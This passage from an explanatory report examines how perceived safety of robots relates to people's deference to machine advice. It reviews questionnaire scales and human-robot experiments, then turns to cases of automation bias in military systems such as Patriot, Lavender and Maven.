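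Things other than the robot can also affect how people feel. Kulic and Croft asked people how closely they were attending to the robot's movement, to rule out distraction as the cause of their feelings. The Godspeed scale has no such question. In the drone experiments, volunteers rated their emotional state after a series of decisions about whether to kill people, so a low "safety" score could mean that the task had upset them.

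### Two pairs instead of three

Holbrook and colleagues shortened the scale for their drone experiments. They dropped one pair, leaving two about calm and agitation, which correlated at 0.67. With two questions, the formula for alpha gives:

α = (2 × 0.67) / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80

A third pair that correlated with the first two as strongly as they did with each other would have raised alpha to 0.86. One that correlated with them at only 0.2 would have lowered it to 0.62, so dropping a weakly correlated pair can make a score more reliable, even though longer scales are usually more reliable.

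A reliability of 0.80 is good enough for most purposes. If the true correlation between feeling safe and a perfectly measured behaviour were 0.30, the correlation measured with the two-pair score would be about 0.27.

The change in meaning is a bigger problem than the random error. In the 2009 experiment, the robot's speed correlated more strongly with surprise than with anxiety or agitation. Researchers who remove the surprise pair may therefore miss part of how people react to sudden movements. Their scores also can't be compared with scores based on all three pairs, although both are called Godspeed perceived safety.

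### Asking the public what makes a robot safe

For *New measurement of psychological safety for humanoid*, Kamide, Mae and colleagues (2012) showed 919 ordinary Japanese people videos of 11 humanoid robots and asked them to describe in their own words how safe each one seemed. Five psychologists sorted the descriptions into categories, which became the basis for the scale's questions. Another 2,624 Japanese participants then rated the same 11 robots.

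A factor analysis of these ratings produced six factors: performance, humanness, acceptance, harmlessness, toughness and agency. Performance, acceptance, harmlessness and toughness mattered most for how safe humanoids seemed in general.

This scale has a much better foundation than three pairs tested on 16 people, and the open descriptions could reveal concerns the researchers would not have thought of. It also defines safety much more broadly. Only harmlessness is close to the everyday meaning of safety, while performance is about how well the robot works. In a study of advice, a high score could mean that people thought the robot was competent, which is a reason to follow it whether or not they felt safe.

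HRI Scale Database's *Psychological Safety Scale* lists 33 questions in the scale's final version and notes that the scale applies only to humanoids. The reviewers found a measure of reliability in the paper but no second test of the factor structure or test of validity. Kamide and colleagues also used the same 11 robots to generate and test the questions, so the six factors may not hold for other robots, let alone an armed drone or a box with cameras.

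### Discomfort with robots

The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), which Carpinella and colleagues published in 2017, has 18 words in three groups. Two of the groups, warmth and competence, come from research on how people judge each other. The third, discomfort, emerged from factor analyses. Its six words are scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful and aggressive.

People use the scale to rate, from 1 to 9, how closely each word is "associated with the category robots", according to HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024). To measure reactions to one robot, a researcher would have to change the wording. The database's reviewers credit the developers with testing factor structure, reliability and validity, but note that they never explicitly defined discomfort. Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether there is a good reason to group the discomfort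 words together. Scary, dangerous and aggressive suggest a threat, but awkward does not, because a robot can be awkward without frightening anyone.

The Portuguese study mainly aimed to validate a translation of this scale. The original structure did not fit the answers well, so Oliveira and colleagues tested seven models in turn and kept 11 of the 18 words. They dropped "awkward" and "awful" from Discomfort, which left it more clearly about threat. But they chose the words and measured the final fit with the same 185 people, and had no new sample to check it on, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

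They also asked people to complete the scale again about two weeks later, and 85 did. The two discomfort scores correlated at 0.61, compared with 0.83 for warmth and 0.41 for competence. The average discomfort score did not change significantly, so some people must have become less uncomfortable and others more so. A single discomfort score is of limited use for predicting how someone will behave on another day.

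People who associated robots with discomfort also rated them as less likeable, less intelligent and less safe on the Godspeed scales. The correlation with safety is expected if both scales work. But the correlations with likeability and intelligence mean that the discomfort words may partly measure a general dislike of robots.

### Attitudes that people bring with them

The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), which Nomura and colleagues published in 2006, measures dislike of robots directly. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot". The three groups of statements cover interacting with robots, their influence on society, and robots with human traits such as emotions.

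In *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (NARS) Translations*, Bartneck reproduces an 18-statement Japanese version from a 2005 study that compared attitudes across cultures. The questionnaire asks people to answer quickly, on first impressions, and one statement is about the prospect of a job that involves using robots. The later Portuguese version has 12 statements in two groups instead of three. Oliveira and colleagues found alphas of 0.83 and 0.80 for these groups, up from 0.75 and 0.73 in its first validation study.

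The scale's statements are about robots in general, so it cannot measure whether one robot seems safer than another. It is more useful when given before an experiment, to check whether people who already dislike robots respond differently to the one they meet.

### What the database ratings measure

George Mason University hosts the HRI Scale Database, whose founders wanted to help researchers choose between scales like these. A panel of experts reads the paper in which the developers presented or validated a scale and answers 13 questions about it:

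- Two are about whether the developers defined what they wanted to measure and whether the final questions match that definition.
- One is about how they came up with the questions.
- One is about whether they had at least ten participants for each initial question.
- Seven are about how they analysed the answers and chose the final questions, including whether they published the full initial set and tested the structure a second time.
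- Two are about whether they reported reliability and validity.

Each "yes" earns one point, and the rating is the percentage of points earned. The table gives the ratings from the HRI Scale Database index. The Godspeed and RoSAS ratings apply to the whole questionnaire, not just the part about safety or discomfort.

| Scale | What people rate | Length | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godspeed perceived safety (2009) | Their own emotional state | 3 word pairs | 23% |
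| Psychological safety of humanoids (2012) | A humanoid they have watched | 33 questions | 46% |
| RoSAS discomfort (2017) | Robots in general | 6 words | 85% |
| NARS (2006) | Their attitudes to robots in general | 12 statements (Portuguese), 18 (early Japanese) | 69% |
| Perceived Danger (2025) | An encounter with one robot | 12 questions | 100% |

According to HRI Scale Database, a paper earns a point if it contains "some information" relevant to a rating question, so a high rating does not mean that the results were strong. All the rating questions count equally, so developers lose as much for not publishing their scale's initial questions as for not testing validity at all.

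Each rating applies to a single paper, so later evidence may not affect it. The Godspeed rating is based on the 2009 paper and reflects neither the poor results in Portugal nor the better ones in Poland. Two versions of one trust questionnaire, the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, have ratings of 62% and 23%. Some very widely used instruments also have low ratings, including the NASA Task Load Index, a measure of mental workload (38%), and the System Usability Scale (23%).

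Small differences in the ratings mean little, because the published figures are sometimes inconsistent by a point. The page for the Kamide scale gives it seven of 13 points, or 54%, but the index lists it at 46%, or six points. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) states a rating of 23%, or three points, but the reviewers tick four of the 13 questions, which would be 31%.

Some of the reviewers' judgements are also debatable. They give the Godspeed paper no credit for discussing where its questions came from, although Bartneck and colleagues trace them to earlier studies. But the reviewers accept that the questions match the definitions, even though none of the safety pairs is about danger.

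Godspeed would still score below the scales at the top of the list if these points were corrected. Bartneck and colleagues published no factor analysis or loadings, and those omissions are a serious concern for anyone choosing a scale. The database's advice is to read the papers instead of relying on the rating alone.

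## Does feeling safe with a robot make people defer to it?

Feeling safe with a robot could make people more or less likely to defer to it. People who feel at ease might listen to it more because they trust it or have stopped looking out for its mistakes, while people who are afraid of it might give in to avoid a confrontation. The first effect should make reversals more common when perceived safety is high, and the second should make them more common when it is low.

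Feeling safe and feeling afraid could both make operators defer to a robot. If the calmest and most frightened operators deferred more than those in between, perceived safety and deference might be uncorrelated overall, even though feelings had a large effect. It also matters whether operators who defer believe the robot or merely submit to it.

### Safety ratings in the drone experiments

The drone experiments provide the most direct evidence, because the same people rated the robot's safety and had the chance to defer to it. In the first experiment, Holbrook and colleagues detected no difference in safety ratings or deference between the physical robot and its projection, so comparing these two groups cannot show whether feeling safe affects deference.

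In the second experiment, safety ratings did differ between the robots.

| Virtual robot | Average safety rating (out of 5) | Identifications reversed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 4.22 | 67.9% |
| Talking device | 4.24 | 68.9% |
| Device with text box | 4.47 | 65.1% |

Participants rated the text-box device safest but deferred to it least, the opposite of what we would expect if feeling safe with a robot made people defer to it. But the differences are small. Only the difference in safety ratings between the humanoid and the text-box device was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and the differences in reversal rates could easily be due to chance.

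A rough calculation suggests that feeling safe with a robot does not, by itself, strongly increase deference. In the same experiment, the odds of a reversal were 1.9 times as high when a participant's intelligence rating was one standard deviation higher. The text-box device's safety rating was 0.25 points higher than the humanoid's, or about a third of a standard deviation. If safety had as strong an effect as intelligence, the reversal rate should have risen from 67.9% with the humanoid to about 72% with the device, but it was 65.1%. Safety could still have a weaker effect, or a strong one that the device's lack of speech cancelled out.

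The experiment provides even less evidence about fear. All three averages were above 4 out of 5, so few participants can have been frightened of their robot.

### Why these ratings cannot settle the cause

Comparing individuals instead of groups would not solve the problem. Holbrook and colleagues predicted only that intelligence ratings would matter, and left the other ratings, including safety, to exploratory tests in a supplement. Even a strong correlation between safety ratings and reversals could have several explanations.

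One possible explanation is that deferring made the robot seem calmer. Participants rated the robot after the task, during which the talking robots repeated their objections to anyone who kept their answer. Someone who held out in all six disagreements therefore heard more objections than someone who always gave way, and might have rated the robot as more agitated for that reason.

Holbrook and colleagues similarly speculate that the text-box device scored higher because, without a face or gestures to show dissent, it seemed safer than the humanoid. Spoken objections more likely explain the difference, because the talking device had no face or gestures either and scored almost as low as the humanoid.

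Participants who rated the robot as safe also tended to rate it as intelligent and likeable. Since people who thought the robot intelligent deferred more, those who thought it safe would probably have deferred more too, even if feeling safe had no effect of its own.

The two safety items were about calm and agitation, so a low score could reflect participants' distress at the task or the robot's manner rather than a sense of danger.

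### Cadets and a robot dog

A field study at West Point is closer to military practice. During summer training, cadets used a four-legged Spot robot in a practice raid on an urban target and an attack from dense woods. Spot's tasks in such training include reconnaissance, according to the Modern War Institute. The robot appeared partly autonomous, but a trained operator followed the squad and steered it according to the cadets' spoken orders.

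Afterwards, 55 cadets completed the Godspeed questionnaire and rated their trust in the robot from 0% to 100% on a series of statements.

| Godspeed scale | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Likeability | 0.50 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.36 |
| Perceived safety | 0.32 |
| Animacy | 0.12 |
| Anthropomorphism | −0.08 |

Cadets who gave higher safety ratings tended to trust the robot more, but the correlation was 0.32, so safety accounted for only about 10% of the variation in trust. With 55 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.54, so the link could be negligible or as strong as the one for likeability. The researchers left out the "quiescent – surprised" pair because cadets had trouble understanding it, so the safety score is based on two pairs, as in the drone experiments.

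Liking might explain most of the correlation between safety and trust. If safety and likeability ratings correlated at 0.6, for example, and safety had no separate connection with trust, we would still expect safety and trust to correlate at 0.30 (0.6 × 0.50).

Some of the cadets' trust may also have been trust in the robot's operator. In another analysis from research on Spot in military training, people who trusted the operator more also viewed the robot more positively, trusted and relied on it more, and were more willing to use it again.

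The cadets never had to choose between the robot's judgement and their own, because it took orders from them and did not judge who was hostile. Some had little experience of it, because a platoon could leave the robot out of its plan and keep it on standby. The operators also kept it six feet away from everyone, which probably prevented much alarm. The study is therefore evidence that people who feel safe with a robot also tend to say they trust it, but not that they would defer to its judgement.

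### A robot that interrupts, insults and fails

To find out what feeling safe causes, researchers need to be able to change how safe people feel. In *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021) did this by varying the behaviour of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, across five rounds of a quiz it played with 27 young adults. The participants filled in questionnaires after each round.

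| Robot's behaviour | Perceived safety (1–5) | Sense of control (1–8) | Trust (0–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.70 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
| Belittled the person's answers | 3.34 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
| Briefly unpredictable | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
| Came close and demanded answers | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
| Failed to understand speech | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

In the unpredictable round, the robot announced an error and went to sleep for 30 seconds. It then woke, approached with an alarm sounding, and opened and closed its hands about 0.6 metres from the person. The researchers designed this round to reduce perceived safety, but it had no significant effect. They suggest that people saw the errors as trivial because the robot could still run the quiz.

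Perceived safety fell much further when the robot stood 0.6 metres away, set arithmetic problems and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds. It fell about as far when the robot stopped responding and marked correct answers wrong. Participants always played the normal round first, so novelty may partly explain that round's high ratings.

When a person felt safer in one round than in another, they also tended to feel more comfortable (a correlation of 0.78) and more in control (0.72), and to trust the robot more (0.67). But the safety questionnaire included questions about comfort, control and the robot's reliability, so these correlations are partly due to overlapping questions.

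The averages for each round are more informative. Participants seemed to feel about equally unsafe with the demanding robot and the failing robot, yet trust was 68% for the demanding robot and 43% for the failing one. They apparently distinguished between a robot that was unpleasant and one that did not work, as people should when deciding whether to follow a robot's advice.

Individual differences complicate any comparison between people who feel safe and people who don't. Participants who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, felt less safe (a correlation of −0.56) and less in control (−0.74). Men felt safer than women on average (3.67 compared with 3.06), although there were only ten men. An anxious person might also defer because they doubt their own answer. Researchers who saw only the ratings and reversals could mistake this self-doubt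 for fear of the robot.

Participants could ask the robot to answer up to six of the 30 quiz questions for them, which is a possible measure of reliance. Comparing how often they did this after the pleasant and unpleasant rounds would have been a small test of whether feeling safe increases reliance, but none of the study's five research questions was about this.

### Speed, distance and predictability

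The way a robot moves can also make people uneasy. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 adults load boxes onto a virtual warehouse robot that travelled at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres per second. Participants rated their fear and surprise from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much").

The robot's speed made no difference to fear or surprise when the robot and the person moved along a straight aisle. When they had to go round the end of a shelf, average fear rose from 1.05 at the lowest speed to 1.29 at the highest, and surprise from 1.32 to 1.72. These ratings are still very low, perhaps because people knew that a virtual robot could not hurt them. The robot's height, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, affected neither rating.

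In this experiment too, feeling safe and trusting the robot did not always go together. Participants were no more afraid of the slowest robot than of the medium-speed one, but they trusted it slightly less (91.6% compared with 92.9%), perhaps because a slow robot can seem harmless without seeming very capable.

Haney and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people generally feel safer when a robot keeps a greater distance. They report conflicting findings on speed and suggest that predictability may matter more. The results from the two paths fit that explanation if people found the robot's movements harder to anticipate around a corner.

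Speed had a clearer effect with a real robot that carried people. *Analyzing Human Perceptions of a MEDEVAC Robot in a Simulated Evacuation Scenario* (Jordan, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) tested 61 students with a wheeled robot built for medical evacuation. The robot collected one student, who played a casualty, and carried them to an ambulance point while another student stood beside its route. The robot drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 metres per second, or a researcher secretly drove it at 0.5.

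Students felt safest when the robot moved at 0.3 metres per second. On a five-point scale, their safety ratings were 0.41 points lower at 0.5 metres per second and another 0.39 points lower at 0.75. Because the ratings fell steadily as speed rose, speed alone could explain the results. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of autonomy because the researcher always drove the robot at a speed it never used by itself.

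### Feeling safe with a rescuer and trusting it

*Integrating Perceptions*, which analyses what appears to be the same evacuation experiment, looks more closely at the connection with trust. Its measure of safety is an index from 0 to 1 that combines the robot's movements with each person's ratings. In simplified form, it is:

index = (spare distance / full range)^ρ

The spare distance is how far away the robot is, minus its stopping distance and a minimum gap of 0.46 metres. The full range is the difference between that gap and 3.7 metres, at which the researchers treat a stationary robot as completely safe. They chose ρ for each person to make the index match that person's safety ratings as closely as possible. A low ρ means that someone tolerates a robot at close quarters. For example, when the spare distance is half the full range, the index is 0.82 for a person with a ρ of 0.29, the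 average for casualties, but only 0.51 for a person with a ρ of 0.97, the average for bystanders.

Among casualties, the index correlated at 0.49 with trust in the robot to perform well. Among bystanders, the correlation was 0.29, which was not significant. Casualties depended on the robot to carry them, so their trust in its performance may have had more to do with their own safety. That would matter for threat identification, because a drone operator far from the target is in no physical danger from a bad verdict.

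However, the index is a doubtful measure of how safe people felt. Between the first and second trials at each setting, the average index fell from 0.88 to 0.83, and the researchers concluded that repeated exposure had made the casualties feel less safe. But their actual ratings rose on average from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5.

The two papers also report different results on who felt safer. Jordan and colleagues found no overall difference between casualties and bystanders in general perceived safety. For the same question, *Integrating Perceptions* gives averages of 4.23 out of 7 for casualties and 5.46 for bystanders, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The effect of speed is better established than the experiment's findings on roles or repeated exposure.

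### Do people yield to an intimidating robot?

If fear makes people yield, they might step aside for a robot designed to look dominant. *Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 21 people who repeatedly walked past a Spot robot or crossed its path. The robot either trotted on straight legs with its arm raised, to look dominant, or crawled on bent legs with its arm pulled in, to look submissive.

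Participants rated the submissive robot as safer (3.5 compared with 3.2 out of 5), and 11 of the 21 described the dominant one more negatively, using words such as "intimidating". But one participant thought the submissive robot's low crouch looked like an animal stalking its prey and preferred the dominant robot.

Hashimoto and colleagues found no evidence that the robot's submissive posture made people keep closer to it or cross in front of it more often, though they had expected both. Across all trials, people reached the crossing point first 81.5% of the time.

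This is some evidence that people do not yield out of fear, but the test was weak. The robot's top speed was 0.5 metres per second, well below a normal walking pace, so people could usually cross first without conflict. All participants already knew about Spot, and only three had a negative attitude towards it. Letting a robot pass is also a much smaller concession than accepting its classification of someone as an enemy.

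Anxiety was almost unrelated to trust in the patrol simulation, and most people who suspected a bomb threat in the dormitory experiment still let the robot in. These results are similarly inconclusive because people in both studies may not have been afraid of the robot itself.

People escaping a fire might follow a robot because fear of the fire makes them welcome its help, even if the robot itself doesn't intimidate them. A soldier under attack might likewise rely on a robot that seemed completely safe, so an experiment needs to measure fear of the robot separately from fear of the situation.

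### An experiment that could separate ease from fear

None of these experiments changed how safe people felt and then measured whether they gave up their own judgement about a threat. The drone experiments measured deference without setting out to change perceived safety. In the quiz, warehouse, evacuation and robot-dog experiments, which did change perceived safety, participants had no threat to identify.

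A better experiment would combine the two by randomly assigning people to do the drone task with a calm, neutral or intimidating version of the same robot. The intimidating version might move quickly between trials and stand close to the participant, while the calm one moved slowly and kept its distance. All three would give the same verdicts in the same words. The neutral version is essential because if ease and fear both increased deference, the calm and intimidating robots might produce equal reversal rates.

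The hardest part would be changing how safe the robot seems without changing how competent it seems. When Pepper came close and demanded answers, average trust also fell by about 18 percentage points. If the intimidating robot also seemed less able, a drop in deference would not show that fear was the cause. After a practice round and before the robot's first real verdict, participants should rate how dangerous it seems and how able it seems at the task.

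Researchers could also monitor how safe people feel during the task, but facial expressions aren't a reliable measure. Akalin and colleagues trained software to tell from them whether someone's perceived safety was high or low, and it was right only 56% or 57% of the time. Heartbeat and skin conductance, recorded by a wristband, worked better.

To distinguish belief from submission, half the participants in each group could give their second answer in private, knowing that the robot would never learn it. If people yield to avoid a confrontation, the intimidating robot should cause more reversals in public than in private. Privacy should make little difference if people defer because they feel at ease and believe the robot. The final decision about whether to fire should be private for the same participants and public for the rest.

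The robot should also be right more often than chance, and participants should have a way to recognise good advice, such as a picture they can inspect again. Researchers could then see whether relaxed people accept mainly correct advice or accept more advice whether it is right or wrong.

Such an experiment would need more people than most of those above. Suppose each person faces six disagreements, people reverse their decisions about 58% of the time on average, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between two groups. They would need about 65 people per group if everyone is equally likely to reverse and each decision is independent, but about 380 per group if each person either always or never reverses. To detect whether the difference between groups is ten points larger or smaller when people answer in public than in private, they would need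 about four times as many people in total.

The robot Pepper lowered people's perceived safety by 0.73 points on a five-point scale within a few minutes, just by standing too close and repeatedly bothering them with arithmetic questions. A robot would therefore not have to terrify people to make them feel less safe.

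## What records of real weapon systems show

In the drone and aircraft experiments, researchers knew what each person thought before receiving the advice and whether the advice was right. Investigators of a wartime shootdown or airstrike have to work out both afterwards, and governments often withhold some of the findings. The best-documented cases come from air defence, where a crew may have a minute or less to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

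### Patriot crews and two friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. It has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a psychologist who began working with it in the late 1970s, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 22 March they killed the pilot and navigator of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April they killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 (The Register, 2004).

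The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings on the first case. The air-defence crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. The aircraft did not answer an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the crew fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

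The crew accepted a wrong classification, but there is no sign that they gave up a judgement of their own to do so. The Tornado's symbol was already labelled when they first saw it. Experimenters would call this an error of commission rather than a reversal.

Patriot's software already treated a missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so a crew who queried the IFF and took the silence as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

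The inquiry found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement, but it criticised those rules and the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of just those Iraq was known to have. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. They also had no direct link to their headquarters, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

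The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in this war but only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. Suppose a system recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would still raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements that the panel describes were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against missiles. Patriot stopped at least eight of these and probably the ninth, and none of them caused any damage. Because trusting the system was right most of the time, it is hard to say that crews should have trusted it less in general, but they needed a way to recognise the exceptions.

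The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and recommended more operator control. But it also wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong, and its full report is classified. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing that similarly recommended running the system manually. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as combinations of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that used the automatic settings by default.

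### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong conclusion

In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

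The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim, that the crew misread correct information or passed it on wrongly. The ship's recordings showed an airliner that was climbing and sending a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them and associated it with a military code. This is different from rejecting a machine's identification of the plane as a civilian airliner.

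An operator who distrusts a system might follow it more often after seeing proof of its accuracy, but one who misreads an altitude under fire needs a clearer display or someone to check the reading. The Vincennes is also a reason for caution about the Defense Science Board's advice, because the ship's crew had plenty of control and still made the wrong identification.

### How long did Israeli officers look?

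Lavender is a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers that the army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people for assassination, with little human oversight. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian.

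The Israeli military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, also think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

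Nobody has published review times that would settle the matter, and review times alone would not measure deference. An officer might confirm a well-documented target in 20 seconds, or spend an hour rereading the same faulty intelligence that the software used. If commanders accept a low probability that a target is a militant, an officer might also doubt a case after careful review and approve it because the rules allow it.

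Some critics blame the institution. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. If these critics are right, the officers' approval was partly a formality, and their personal trust in the software made little difference. This could also explain why Israeli personnel were more reluctant to act on software than on human intelligence in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, where they could refuse a strike without consequences.

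### Maven finds a vehicle in Syria

The Pentagon's Project Maven began as an effort to detect objects in drone footage. It now includes the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes one early use. In 2019, while US special forces were raiding Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home.

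Nobody had an opinion about the vehicle before Maven detected it, so the commander had no judgement to reverse. On this account, the software also did not establish that the people in the vehicle were hostile. A person had to identify them as hostile, and did so because Maven had drawn attention to the vehicle. Experiments in which the adviser answers "enemy" or "civilian" do not capture this kind of influence.

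The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi also examined Maven's introduction in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven on a far larger scale when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this average doesn't show how long people spent on each decision, because many people worked at once and planners could have prepared targets before the war.

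Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. His statement describes who decides, but not how often that person rejects a recommendation.

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike with two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports these findings and summarises a Bloomberg investigation into how the school became a target.

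Unnamed sources involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven then included it among the recommended targets. The sources said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The retired general David Petraeus has said that a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

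Other reports put less weight on AI. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they thought was an ordinary human error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN of repeated warnings that target intelligence was years out of date and needed rechecking, and said that bypassing those warnings contributed directly to the strike.

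These explanations are compatible. Staff might have ignored the warnings because they trusted Maven, or because they were short of time and would have ignored them even if they had been using paper files. Only the first would be overtrust in the machine. To tell the two reasons apart, investigators would need to know what the staff had seen, what they believed about Maven's checks, and whether anyone had objected to this particular site.

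If Maven and the people reviewing its recommendations used the same outdated record, they would have made the same mistake. An officer who confirmed the target against that record would have added no independent evidence, much like the Patriot crew with their IFF query. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties have often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies current procedures can speed up such errors.

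Published accuracy figures for Maven do not settle the question either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. If those rates applied to a choice between two equally likely answers, and the errors were independent, Maven would be right in 22% of disagreements, so analysts should overrule it. But the figures are at least two years old and measure object recognition in images, whereas the alleged error at Minab was in a record of the building's use.

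The Pentagon has its own findings but had not published them by late November. An official quoted by KEYT in July said that investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. In a letter published that month by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators asked whether the military had enough targeting staff and adequate procedures for validating targets.

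### Why the records give no reversal rate

Military records may show how often operators disagreed with a machine but then deferred to it, but governments rarely publish machine advice that an operator overruled. Shabibi notes that even the number of early strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted is classified.

Strike counts don't show how often officers defer to a system's recommendations, because they include only the strikes that somebody approved. The 13,500 strikes in Iran could have come from 13,600 recommendations, with officers refusing fewer than 1%, or from 27,000, with officers refusing half. Even a complete list of refusals would not show how many of the approving officers had initially disagreed.

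The cases that become public are also unusual, because investigators examine a shootdown when the wrong people have died. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft in 2003, but no inquiry collected the cases in which a crew doubted a hostile symbol and correctly held fire. Accidents alone therefore cannot show how often crews defer to the system.

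Researchers would also need to know which identifications were correct, and the parties often disagree about that. In Syria, the survivor and the US military gave incompatible accounts of who was in the vehicle. In the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026), Cooper says the Minab school stood on an active cruise missile base. That might explain why the site was on a target list, but it would not make the pupils combatants.

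Rules of engagement also affect whether a crew fires. The Patriot crew had permission to fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Under a stricter rule, the same crew might have trusted the system just as much and still held fire. A high approval rate may therefore reflect what commanders permit more than how willing operators are to defer to the system.

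### What policy asks of the human

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It lets the appropriate level vary with the circumstances. The directive covers weapons, so how it applies to software that only recommends targets is less clear.

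Requiring human judgement does not ensure that the judgement is independent of the machine. In the Tornado case, people had about a minute to think, followed their rules and made the decision to fire themselves. But they had almost no information except the machine's classification and a check that the machine had already made.

International texts address over-reliance more directly. The political declaration on military AI calls for personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that suit the context. The May 2025 draft text from the UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft does not specify which measures or how much bias is acceptable. Kahn and colleagues point out that algorithm aversion can be just as harmful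 but gets less attention. A state could reduce automation bias to zero by teaching operators to reject everything the system tells them, including correct warnings that a target is civilian.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Those negotiations will determine whether the 2025 wording on automation bias is kept.

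### Remedies for over-reliance

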